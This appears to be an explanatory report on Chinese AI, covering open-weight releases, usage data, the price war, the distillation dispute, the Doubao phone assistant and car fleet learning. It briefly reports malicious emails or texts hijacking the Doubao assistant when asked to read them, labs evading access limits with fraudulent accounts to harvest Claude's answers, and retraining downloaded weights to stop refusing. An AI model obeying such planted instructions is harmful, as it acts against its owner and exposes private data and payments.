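Another explanation is that sharing helps labs with little compute catch up. Kai-Fu Lee's forecasts about data fared badly, but he is more persuasive here. He compares Chinese labs to a study group whose members build on each other's published work. DeepSeek's use of ByteDance's Hyper-Connections is a clear example.

Kotasthane and colleagues reject the related claim that Chinese labs publish weights because they lack the chips to serve all their users. If that were true, they argue, the labs with the fewest chips would be the most open, but Alibaba has the most computing power in China and has published the most. This was a good argument in 2025, but events in 2026 have weakened it. Moonshot ran short of computing power and had to stop accepting new users days after it launched Kimi K3, according to The Insider's *Белый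 дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. It published the model's weights, while Alibaba kept several of its best models closed.

Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, said in March 2024 that closed models would win and that publishing weights was something laggards did to stir things up. Moonshot then fell behind and published the weights of its own models. In August 2025 Yang described the decision as a mixture of belief and tactics. He said openness didn't improve the base model but brought in customers, such as a start-up that trains a legal agent on top of Kimi.

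Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said it earns a company respect. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese open models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), also describes credibility among researchers as a reason for labs to publish. The government's interest in prestige seems to have come later. Kotasthane and colleagues found no evidence that the state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough, though Xi Jinping endorsed open-source AI in person at the Shanghai conference in July 2026.

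There is less evidence for two other motives, undercutting American labs and collecting subsidies. Free Chinese models do threaten the revenue of American labs, but nobody has shown that a Chinese company published a model for that purpose, and its Chinese competitors suffer too. Some provinces give labs vouchers that cover 20 to 50 percent of their cloud bills for training, but a lab can use these whether or not it publishes the weights.

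### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, many Chinese labs at first built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. DeepSeek released a strong general model, V3, in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted many problems with checkable answers, software marked the results, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct ones. The process used 512 Nvidia H800s, weaker chips that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. DeepSeek also reduced the computing it needed with a mixture-of-experts design, which divides a model into many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each token.

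R1 alarmed investors because it suggested that good AI might need far fewer chips. Nvidia lost more market value in a day than any company had before in US history, and technology stocks lost roughly $1 trillion. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute R1's appeal to its being free, cheap to run and good enough, though it wasn't the best model for every purpose. DeepSeek had also chosen a licence that allowed almost any use, whereas V3's had limited large-scale commercial use.

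The other companies reacted quickly. Tsai said that Alibaba's AI engineers cancelled their holidays and slept on the office floor until they had a competitive model. The search company Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. In the United States, OpenAI announced plans for a more open model (Fortune, 2025) and released gpt-oss that August.

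As of 4 December 2025, 22 Chinese open models ranked above the best American one, gpt-oss-120b, on the voting site Arena. Consumer companies made nine of them, eight from Alibaba and one from the food delivery company Meituan. Start-ups made the other thirteen, seven from DeepSeek and three each from Z.ai and Moonshot. The top two models came from Z.ai and Moonshot. Companies that release many versions can take more places in the ranking, so the top places are probably more informative than the count.

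The start-ups have stayed ahead since then. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open model so far, and it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on several tests, though it trailed both companies' flagship models. Alibaba replied in August by publishing the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for K3.1 Pro, released the model in October and published its weights on 4 November. A month later, K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

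So start-ups did more than consumer companies to move the frontier of open models, though Alibaba can claim a little of the credit because it invested in several start-ups. Alibaba did more to get open models to users. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that small labs put their effort into one flagship, while a company with its own cloud can maintain models of many sizes. Stored at one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes and needs at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B, which has about 35 billion parameters, fits on one such chip.

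Jin and colleagues compared official Chinese and American releases with 1,792 versions that outside developers had adapted from them. The best adaptations repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, and their advantage was largest among small models (those with fewer than 10 billion parameters).

### Who uses Chinese open models

Nobody has a complete count of how widely these models are used, because companies can run a downloaded model on their own computers without reporting it. Most figures come from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of its downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8 percent for American developers. Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family in September 2025 and has since passed a billion downloads. These figures measure interest more than use, since an automated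 test may download the same model every night, while a bank may download it once and use it to serve a million customers.

Paid traffic is better evidence. On the developer platform OpenRouter, Chinese open models rose from 1.2 percent of use in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent a year later. In the October 2026 week when Xiaomi's model ranked third there, Chinese models held the top five places. But OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models, and its figures leave out large companies with contracts for Claude or ChatGPT.

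*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) is the most careful study, and it covers scientists. Dunivin searched the full text of 21 million articles for the names of language models, then used software to pick out papers that used a model in the research, excluding those that only mentioned one or used a chatbot to tidy the prose. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Dunivin focused on papers that used a single family of models, because the researchers had to pick one, and set aside those that compared several.

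Among papers that used a single model family, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9 percent in 2023 to 44.2 percent by 2026, while the share using open-weight models reached 44.0 percent. Chinese models made up 61 percent of the open-weight choices, and 83 percent of those were Qwen, so Qwen accounted for about half of all open-weight choices. Meta's Llama had 8.6 percent of the single-family papers, OpenAI's gpt-oss 0.7 percent and Kimi 0.1 percent. Research takes time to publish, so these figures are a poor guide to the models of mid-2026.

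Much of this use is in China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1 percent of 2026 papers linked to a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model, compared with 15.4 percent of papers by authors with Chinese names working elsewhere and 9.2 percent of papers with no visible link to China. Researchers in China used non-Chinese open models slightly less than others did, so the gap doesn't reflect a greater preference for open models in general. The estimates are weakened by missing data, as Dunivin could identify the authors' country for only 39.5 percent of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. Even so, Chinese open models have spread abroad, with their share of use in papers with no visible link to China rising from 0.3 percent to 9.2 percent in three years.

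Jin and colleagues found instead that Chinese and American researchers engage with Chinese open models at similar rates. But they counted model names in titles and abstracts, a method that includes many papers that test Qwen alongside competing models. An American group may well benchmark Qwen and then use GPT for its own work.

Researchers found almost no mention of Qwen or DeepSeek in US patents, while Llama, ChatGPT and Claude appear often. They suspect that lawyers prefer not to mention Chinese models, and that patents therefore understate the models' commercial use. Publication delay could also explain some of the difference, since the patent office normally publishes applications about 18 months after filing, and Chinese models became popular abroad only in 2025.

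### Did export controls push Chinese companies towards openness?

Jin and colleagues argue that American restrictions made open models more valuable to China. A developer who fears losing access to foreign chips or services has good reason to prefer a model that nobody can switch off. Their main evidence is activity on GitHub, where programmers share code and can "fork" a project by copying it to their own account to work on. They looked at the five weeks before and after each of four US policy events between August 2022 and December 2024. After these events, language-model projects gained 0.143 weekly forks each from developers classed as Chinese and 0.012 from those classed as American.

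The difference is one extra fork per project every seven or eight weeks, and it is uncertain who made those forks. The researchers didn't know where developers lived, so they assigned forks made before 18:00 to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub's records normally use universal time, in which the hours before 18:00 include the whole European working day and the morning in New York. DeepSeek also released V3 in the same month as the last of the four events, and that release would have drawn attention to language models regardless of what the US government did.

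Even a clean result would apply to developers who copy code, whereas the argument is about companies that decide to publish models. The researchers note that China's government was promoting open source before the 2022 chip controls, and Meta published Llama under no export controls. Moonshot and Baidu both opened their models after R1's success, which looks like a more direct cause. Export controls probably did shape what Chinese labs research. After 2022, China's output of papers on compression and efficient inference grew relative to America's, and people most readily download small, cheap models.

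### The price war and its effect abroad

Anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open model, so its price tends to fall towards the cost of the chips and electricity. Chinese companies have also been cutting the prices of their own services. In late May 2026 Xiaomi cut the price of its MiMo V2.5 model by 99 percent, and DeepSeek lowered its prices too. Tencent then reduced the price of one translation model by nearly 70 percent, MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 series, and ByteDance offered a smaller version of its video generator Seedance at half price. Alibaba took 50 percent off Qwen3.7-Max for a midsummer shopping festival. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026), published in a newspaper that Alibaba owns, lists these price cuts.

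Falling list prices are consistent with the finding that Chinese token prices doubled within a year. Companies cut the prices of older and smaller models and run promotions, while their customers move to larger models that cost more per token, which can raise the average bill.

American labs are vulnerable to cheap Chinese models because they plan to pay for data centres with the fees they charge for their own. *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (Chan, 2026) says Chinese models have about 90 percent of the capability of American ones at a fraction of the cost. An investor cited by Kotasthane and colleagues says Indian start-ups that switched to Chinese models have cut their AI costs by "an order of magnitude".

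The best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026, according to Epoch AI. A closed lab can therefore charge a premium for a given level of ability for about four months before a cheap alternative arrives. It can keep charging a premium if it releases a better model in that time, and large companies still pay extra for the newest American models. The price war thus leaves American labs with less money for research but a stronger reason to release better models quickly, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

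The spread of Chinese open-weight models has made open models more attractive to Americans. Jin and colleagues note that Nvidia and other technology companies now argue that American leadership depends partly on open models. They also note that the US Department of Energy has started an initiative to develop such models for science.

### The dispute over distillation

American labs accuse several Chinese labs of reaching the frontier by copying their models. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' answers, according to Just Security. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to reach Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba's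 Qwen team had run the largest campaign yet, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu) reports that the campaign involved 25,000 accounts and lasted from 22 April to 5 June.

According to Anthropic's February account, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for training a reasoning model. Other prompts had Claude grade answers or write politically safe replies to questions about Chinese leaders. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.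 It hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't independently verify who was behind the accounts.

The case against Kimi K3 is less clear. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, but he gave no evidence. Researchers complained about the lack of evidence in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). A pseudonymous commentator quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* said that Moonshot was already testing K3 in April or May, before Fable 5 had been available long enough to be distilled. However, Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This is good evidence that the training data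 included text labelled as Claude's, but it doesn't show how the text got there or whether it came from Fable.

Chinese officials have called the American complaints groundless. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the White House memo on distillation as an attempt to keep AI access and competition in line with American interests. Companies also routinely distil their own models, as Anthropic acknowledges, and Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry behaviour begins. Anthropic objects to the fake accounts and the use of its outputs to build a competitor.

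To estimate roughly how much all this could matter, suppose each exchange with Claude produced 5,000 tokens, enough for a long answer and its working.

| Lab | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | Tokens at 5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 0.75 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | about 17 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | about 65 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | about 144 billion |

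Zhu Wenjia of ByteDance has said that it takes a few trillion distilled tokens to improve a model quickly. Alibaba's estimated total is well under a tenth of that, and DeepSeek's is trivial. The true totals could be larger, because a programming agent's exchanges may run to ten times the assumed length and some campaigns may have gone unnoticed. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, reached a similar view in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He expected the Claude data to make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's V4 but described much broader use at Moonshot and MiniMax.

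A few billion well-chosen tokens from a frontier model can be valuable training data. According to *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), such synthetic data gives a lab a very good start in teaching a model to reason, but it is far from the main reason for Chinese progress. Chinese labs have an obvious incentive to use distillation, since Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* gives distillation more weight. It describes Chinese papers, many by researchers with military or defence industry ties, on how to extract American models' reasoning and avoid detection. Those papers show a deliberate interest in distillation, but not how much it contributed to commercial models such as Qwen.

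Distillation probably saved Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba some months of work on reasoning and programming. It can't have replaced pre-training a model with trillions of parameters, which takes many trillions of tokens and many chips. Chan also thinks the gap between K3 and the best American models is too narrow for distillation alone to explain.

Western developers now also copy from Chinese models, and they can do so legally. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* discusses Inkling, a Western model whose developer learned from Kimi. Moonshot had made Kimi's weights openly available, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of their models' answers. An American start-up that wants to learn from the strongest model it can lawfully use may therefore choose a Chinese one.

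### Alibaba's return to closed flagships

Alibaba kept some flagship models closed in 2025, including Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, and held back more of its best models in the spring of 2026. It kept Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max closed, gave away two smaller Qwen3.6 models, and began charging for its programming tool Qwen Code, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. It published Qwen3.8-Max a few weeks after Moonshot announced K3, but on 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model and promised open weights only for smaller versions. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* reports that Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 in coding, just above OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (75.2) and Claude Opus 5.5 (74.2).

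The hypothetical figures from earlier suggest why. If the model is good enough that customers will pay $9,000 a year for it instead of $4,000, then 1,000 of them bring in $11 million. To earn as much from free weights, Alibaba would need 5,500 of the 10,000 adopters on its cloud instead of 3,000. Alibaba therefore gives up more revenue when it releases a better model for free. Small models would have earned little in fees anyway, and they still bring developers to Alibaba's cloud.

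Safety is the other likely reason. Alibaba added safeguards to Qwen4-Max against cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons after a series of incidents raised concern about open models. A company can refuse dangerous requests on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded, and anyone who has them can try to train the model to stop refusing.

Beijing may also want fewer open-weight releases, and regulators have asked companies whether foreigners should remain free to download Chinese weights. Kotasthane and colleagues expect restrictions to begin around late 2028, perhaps with a rule that companies sell their best models through the cloud for about six months before releasing the weights. Alibaba already sells its best model, Qwen4-Max, only through its own services, though no published rule requires this. Moonshot makes this harder for Alibaba because it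 released the weights of a competing model, K3.1 Pro, twelve days before Qwen4-Max went on sale. Alibaba says its model is better at programming, and it will have to stay better for customers to keep paying.

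## The Doubao phone assistant and the apps that refused it

An assistant that runs errands on a phone needs access to other companies' apps as well as a good model, because most of the errands happen inside those apps. ByteDance learned this with the Doubao phone assistant, which operates a phone on its owner's behalf. On 1 December 2025, ByteDance and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE began selling a preview version on a prototype phone, the M153 from ZTE's Nubia brand. The small batch, priced at 3,499 yuan (about $500), sold out the next day, according to the Singapore newspaper 联合早报's *豆包手机将批量上市 样机曾引发巨大争议*.

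Within days, WeChat began closing unexpectedly when owners let the assistant operate it, and some people couldn't log back in for a while. A WeChat representative said the company had taken no specific action and that the assistant may have set off existing security controls, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026). That explanation is plausible, since *Chiếc điện thoại phơi bày hệ sinh thái phức tạp*, from the Vietnamese site Kenh14, describes WeChat's controls as tracking how people swipe, scroll and pause, and treating anything unusual as suspicious. Bank apps told users to switch Doubao off before transferring money.

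ByteDance stopped the assistant from controlling WeChat, and soon also from farming game rewards, making financial transactions and playing competitive games. Tencent's objections went beyond automatic security checks. In January its chairman, Pony Ma, called sending a phone's screen to the cloud "extremely unsafe and irresponsible", according to 世界新聞網. The Doubao team replied that the assistant acts only with the user's permission and neither stores the screens nor trains on them.

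### Two ways to order a taxi

A phone's operating system normally keeps each app from seeing or controlling the others. ZTE gave the Doubao assistant high-level system permissions, so it can see the screen and generate its own taps and swipes. App developers don't have to provide anything for this to work, as 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】字節據報已開啟豆包手機助手正式版項目，料今年次季發布新機* (2026) explains.

Global Times gives the example of a user who says "Book me a car to the office." In outline, an agent that operates the screen would deal with the request like this:

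1. It turns the speech into a goal and finds the office address in its memory of the user.
2. It opens a taxi app and captures an image of the screen.
3. A model works out what the image contains (a map, a destination box, perhaps an advertisement in the way) and chooses the next action.
4. The phone taps the box and types the address. The screen has now changed, so the agent captures it again and repeats the last two steps until it has chosen a type of car.
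5. It stops before payment and hands the phone back to the user.

Small errors add up over such a sequence. Suppose the agent gets each action right 99 percent of the time. If ordering a taxi takes 12 actions, it will complete about 89 percent of orders without a mistake. If comparing prices across several shopping apps takes 40 actions, it will complete about 67 percent without a mistake. These figures are invented, and a good agent notices and corrects some of its mistakes, but they suggest why long errands are hard and why a person should confirm the payment.

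The alternative is an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that a company lets other software send to its servers. The Chinese AI start-up StepFun chose this approach for its phone, the STEPX Neo, and released an early version on 12 October 2026. Its assistant doesn't read the screen or simulate taps. The taxi company Didi is among nearly 100 partners, according to 钛媒体's *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？*. To book the same journey, the assistant would send Didi the pick-up point, the destination and the type of car. Didi's servers would send back a price, and once the passenger agreed, the assistant would send a second command to place the order. The assistant has no advertisements to misread, and Didi can tell that an agent placed the order.

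An app's owner decides what an agent can request from it. Meituan opened its courier errands to StepFun but kept food delivery closed, and WeChat isn't a partner. Didi has refused Doubao, so the assistant can't book a Didi car by tapping the screen. Phone owners have had more success with Caocao, a smaller taxi service.

Alibaba and Tencent also prefer to give AI access through interfaces. Alibaba's Qwen can compare prices, book hotels and order meals through Taobao (shopping), Fliggy (travel), Amap (maps) and Alipay (payments), and it keeps a complete log of its actions, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸AI代理熱…引爆平台生態戰 App廣告曝光、支付入口等恐被「架空」*. In June 2026 WeChat began letting developers connect their mini programmes to AI. The first testers included the online retailer JD, Meituan, KFC, Didi and the travel company Ctrip, according to 聯合新聞網's *不願讓AI操作 豆包手機遭逾百款App拒絕*. Tencent is also working with phone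 makers such as Honor on a system in which the phone's agent passes a request to WeChat and, with authorisation, can use some of its functions.

ByteDance probably started with simulated taps because, as a phone industry source quoted by 經濟通 explained, it had no leverage to get permission from the app companies. By January 2026, ByteDance had reportedly agreed on some common permissions with taxi, food delivery and ticketing companies. The consumer version uses an agreed connection where one exists and otherwise simulates taps.

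### A protocol that changes its default

ByteDance released that version on 14 September 2026, and the first phone to carry it, Nubia's NaviX Ultra, went on sale two days later, starting at 5,999 yuan. A user can point the camera at a room and ask the assistant to find products that match its style and size, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】豆包手機助手發布消費者版本，首款新機9月16日發售*. Nubia announced that sales passed 100 million yuan in the first second. At the starting price, that is about 17,000 phones, far fewer than the Doubao chatbot's users. Nubia has published no sales figure since.

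ByteDance had changed its approach to other companies' apps. It published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets developers declare whether the assistant may operate their apps, and gave them 30 days' notice. According to 罗 (2026), in *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单，腾讯阿里快手美团关联生态应用榜上有名*, a developer can also separately forbid screenshots, simulated typing or changes to content.

During the 30 days, the assistant operated only the phone's built-in apps, ByteDance's own apps and those whose developers had expressly agreed. After 14 October, ByteDance could gradually let the assistant operate the apps of developers who hadn't responded, according to each app's level of risk. Developers can still refuse at any time. The Doubao team promises a response within three working days and updates the list of refusals every Wednesday, according to 东方财富网's *150余款应用拒绝接入！豆包手机助手还能怎么玩？* (2026).

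华龙网's *豆包手机助手，为何被百余款App“拒绝”？* (2026) reproduces a commentary in which the state broadcaster CCTV compared SAEP to robots.txt, the file in which a website tells search engines which pages they may copy. Early websites also feared search engines, and a voluntary convention settled much of the conflict. In the same piece, Zheng Senwen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that a standard declaration makes it cheaper to reach terms with a vast number of apps and lets companies negotiate before a conflict breaks out. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a search engine normally sends visitors to the website, while an agent may spare the user from looking at the app at all, so the app's owner has less to gain from agreeing.

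ByteDance needed a default because it could hardly negotiate with every small developer in China, but the one it chose favours ByteDance. A small developer that has never heard of SAEP will eventually find the assistant tapping through its app, and ByteDance decides how risky that is.

From 24 September, before the 30 days were over, some owners of the new phone also could not stay logged in to *Honor of Kings*, Tencent's popular mobile game. The Doubao team said the assistant had not interacted with the game, and the cause remains unconfirmed. One technology blogger told 钛媒体 that the game's security software may react to a phone merely because it is capable of automation. By 2 October many owners could again play the game by hand.

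### The list of refusals

ByteDance published the list on 14 October. Yicai counted 151 apps, Luo counted 153, and the Shanghai Securities News counted 155 later that night. The list may have grown during the day, or the reporters may have counted related apps differently. The 155-app version breaks down as follows.

| Group | Apps refused | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 66 | WeChat, QQ, *Honor of Kings*, Tencent Meeting |
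| Alibaba | 23 | Taobao, Alipay, Amap, Qwen |
| Kuaishou | 14 | Kuaishou (short video), Kling (AI video) |
| Meituan | 11 | Meituan |
| Ezviz | 7 | Home security apps |
| Others | 34 | Pinduoduo, Xiaohongshu, Didi, DeepSeek, Kimi, two banks, three telecoms operators |

Tencent and Alibaba together account for 57 percent of the list. People can still install these apps and use them by hand (吕, 2026, *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*), but the assistant will not operate them. It still works reliably in ByteDance's and ZTE's own apps. Owners told 钛媒体 that it could also compare prices on JD and fill the shopping basket, leaving them to pay.

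### Why developers refused

ByteDance's list gives no reasons, so outsiders have to infer them from who refused.

Some of the danger is real, whatever the apps' motives for refusing the assistant. An assistant that reads the screen can see private chats, notifications and the one-time codes banks send to confirm payments. It can also follow instructions from someone other than its owner. In February people posted videos in which a malicious email or text message hijacked the assistant after its owner asked it to read the message. The Doubao team said the posts exaggerated the risk and that it had strengthened its defences, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】網傳豆包手機助手涉安全漏洞，豆包*.

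Nobody has settled who pays when an agent makes a mistake. If it sends money to the wrong account, the bank, the user, the AI company and the phone maker could each blame another, as the Korean reporter 최 notes. The bank may not have agreed to the risk, though the user has. An interface helps because the companies can agree on responsibility beforehand.

The app companies also stand to lose advertising. Zhang Yi, head of the research firm iiMedia, gave 钛媒体 the example of booking a hotel through WeChat. The customer passes through several screens, and Tencent can sell advertising on each one. If an agent makes the booking through the same mini programme, Tencent keeps the payment fee and the commission but loses the advertising. The loss is greater when the agent also chooses the seller. If a user says "buy me a kettle" without naming a shop such as JD, ByteDance makes the choice, and merchants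 have less reason to pay Taobao for a high place in its search results. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua thinks a food delivery company in that position would be reduced to organising couriers.

Competition probably explains more of the list than safety does. If payments made a shopping app too dangerous to open, JD would have as much reason to refuse as Taobao, but JD was not on the October list. Kuaishou competes directly with Douyin, and letting an agent scroll through its videos puts no one's money at risk. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, have no shopping business to protect, but they have rival assistants. Alibaba refuses Doubao while letting Qwen order from Taobao, but this is weaker evidence because Alibaba can log what Qwen does and take responsibility for its mistakes. In *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入*, 萬 says that opening these apps to Doubao amounts to letting in a competitor,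 but accepts that banks and telecoms operators have real worries about accounts and privacy.

ByteDance has the same problem with its own apps. An assistant that picked people's videos for them would cut the time they spend on Douyin, and therefore its advertising income. Zhang thinks commissions could make up for the loss if the assistant brings in enough extra orders.

### Banks and payments

On 21 October, a week after the protocol's default changed, ByteDance made an exception for financial apps. It said it would itself restrict the assistant in banking, trust, payment, internet finance and credit apps instead of relying on the companies to refuse. It had already disabled financial transactions on the prototype the previous December. Under SAEP alone, however, it could have enabled them again in the apps of companies that had not refused, and most of the large state banks had not done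 so by 14 October.

The new list had 166 entries. 凤凰网's *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026) lists 22 additions, including the recruitment site Zhaopin, the streaming service Mango TV and Tencent's office agent WorkBuddy. It also lists Didi as new, though other reporters had found it on the earlier list. A single entry now covers all financial apps, so the total understates how many apps are off limits.

A blanket ban is probably right for financial apps, because a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse, while a mistaken taxi booking wastes a few yuan and causes some annoyance. If each bank had decided for itself, customers of banks that were slow to act would also have had less protection than others.

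### Who decides what phone agents may do

China's consumer companies have put agents on phones early because they already have the users, shops and payment systems that agents need. But each company wants people to use its own agent, so China is getting several assistants that each work well mainly in one company's apps. A report in the American publication Lawfare, summarised in The Hans India's *Fragmented apps, devices hinder agentic AI development in China*, argues that closed "do everything" apps such as WeChat and Alipay keep agents away from the messages and payment details they need, and a better language model wouldn't solve this.

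The companies still cooperate in some ways. On 24 November ByteDance opened a public test of Xiaodou, a separate personal assistant that connects to Amap and other services, according to 聯合新聞網. Amap belongs to Alibaba and was on the list of apps that refused screen control. Alibaba seems to object to an agent operating the app without permission. Industry insiders expect companies to agree to open taxi, ticket and food delivery services to agents, but to keep WeChat contacts and bank accounts closed or nearly closed.

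Phone makers could shift this balance. The first Doubao phone was easy to block partly because it was a single model with few users, according to Ren Ju, whose company develops agents that run on phones. Software used by many phone brands would be harder to block. ZTE and Lenovo have been the most eager partners because they trail the market leaders, says Guo Tianxiang of the research firm IDC. Apple and Huawei have their own operating systems and can set terms. Most other Android phone makers earn money from preinstalled apps, app distribution and search, so they are reluctant to let an agent bypass the apps.

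The apps' refusals have made phone agents somewhat safer, at least for now, by keeping an error-prone product away from most private messages while its makers improve it. But they protect users only incidentally, and a crude block on automation could lock out blind people, who operate their phones through the same accessibility functions that agents use. SAEP applies only to the Doubao assistant on two Nubia phones, and someone writing malicious software has no reason to consult it.

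The phone could also give ByteDance records of an agent completing real errands, a kind of feedback it is short of. But ByteDance has promised not to store screens or train on them, and if it keeps that promise, it may get less training data from the phone than the app companies fear.

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued guidelines on AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines call for managing agents' permissions and behaviour, and for better laws and ethical standards. They also promote agents in 19 areas, including health care, education and banking, according to HKU's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026). They set a general direction, and ByteDance then settled the practical questions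 itself in its protocol, such as how to interpret silence and how quickly it must respond to a refusal. CCTV's commentary concluded that a company's initiative would need guidance from the authorities to become an industry standard. Until then, ByteDance is writing rules for its own competitors, although they can opt out.

American companies are having much the same dispute. Amazon blocked Meta's assistant Muse 13 days after its launch, while the online shop platform Shopify has let it in. Amazon also sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose agent shops on Amazon's site. According to 钛媒体, the court accepted that the agent's actions were the user's own but held that Amazon could still block access under its terms of service. Singapore's government published a framework for agents in January 2026, which the HKU note describes as more bottom-up than China's guidelines.

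SAEP is mainly about where an agent may tap, but a bank also needs to know whose agent it is dealing with. American organisations have done more about this. Six US banks have published principles under which an agent must identify itself as an agent and have the customer's explicit authorisation before it accesses an account. The US standards agency NIST and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, are working on ways to verify this.

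## Cars, drones and humanoid robots

Embodied AI refers to systems that control a physical machine, such as a car, a drone or a robot. Chinese companies build huge numbers of these machines and sell many of them cheaply. That could give China a lead in embodied AI even while its language models trail, if the companies can use the machines they sell to improve the software that runs them. Carmakers can do this fairly well, but makers of humanoid robots mostly can't yet.

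### What a carmaker learns from its customers

A car with driver assistance monitors the road with cameras, and often also with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Uploading everything the sensors record would cost too much, so the car saves short clips when something informative happens, such as the driver braking hard, taking back the wheel or steering differently from what the software would have done. The company collects and labels these clips, trains a new version of the driving model on them and tests it in simulation on difficult past cases. It then sends the new version over the mobile network to its customers' cars, which start recording the situations that version handles badly.

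This is called fleet learning, and it helps most with rare events. Suppose a lorry sheds its load in front of a car once every 10 million kilometres. A million cars each driving 30 kilometres a day would encounter this three times a day. A test fleet of 200 cars each driving 300 kilometres a day would encounter it about once every five and a half months.

Since the start of 2026, 70 percent of new passenger cars in China have had combined driver assistance, which steers and controls speed at the same time, according to the industry ministry's figures in Gov.cn's *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems* (2026). More than 30 percent can also follow a planned route, changing lanes and taking exits, a feature the industry calls navigation on autopilot (NOA). EVMagz reports an earlier ministry count of 7.76 million cars sold with combined assistance in the first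 seven months of 2025, or more than a million a month.

These totals overstate the advantage, because each carmaker learns mainly from its own cars and China has dozens of carmakers. Suppliers such as Huawei, which sell driving systems to several brands, can pool some of the recordings. A car that only keeps its lane also produces less useful recordings than one that navigates a city. Training on the recordings also takes chips, which Chinese companies are short of.

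American companies have done well with different kinds of fleets. Hao Chen, in his interview with the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia, says Tesla has arguably the world's most advanced autonomous driving system. Tesla, like the Chinese companies, learns from its customers' driving. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020 using a few hundred cars with more expensive sensors. The Chinese search company Baidu also runs driverless taxis. A large consumer fleet therefore helps, but a company can reach full automation without one.

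### The Xiaomi crash and the rules that followed

On the night of 29 March 2025, three university students died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province. Xiaomi published an account drawn from the car's data. The car was in NOA mode at 116 kilometres an hour, and roadworks had closed the lane ahead. The software detected the obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow the car. The driver took over about a second later and braked, but the car hit the barrier two to four seconds after the warning. Its last confirmed speed was about 97 kilometres an hour.

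At 116 kilometres an hour, a car covers 32 metres every second. Even a quick driver, who reacts in one second, needs about 97 metres to stop on a dry road, 32 to react and 65 to brake. The car covers that distance in about three seconds, which is roughly how long this driver had. The car had also warned the driver to keep hands on the wheel about eight minutes earlier.

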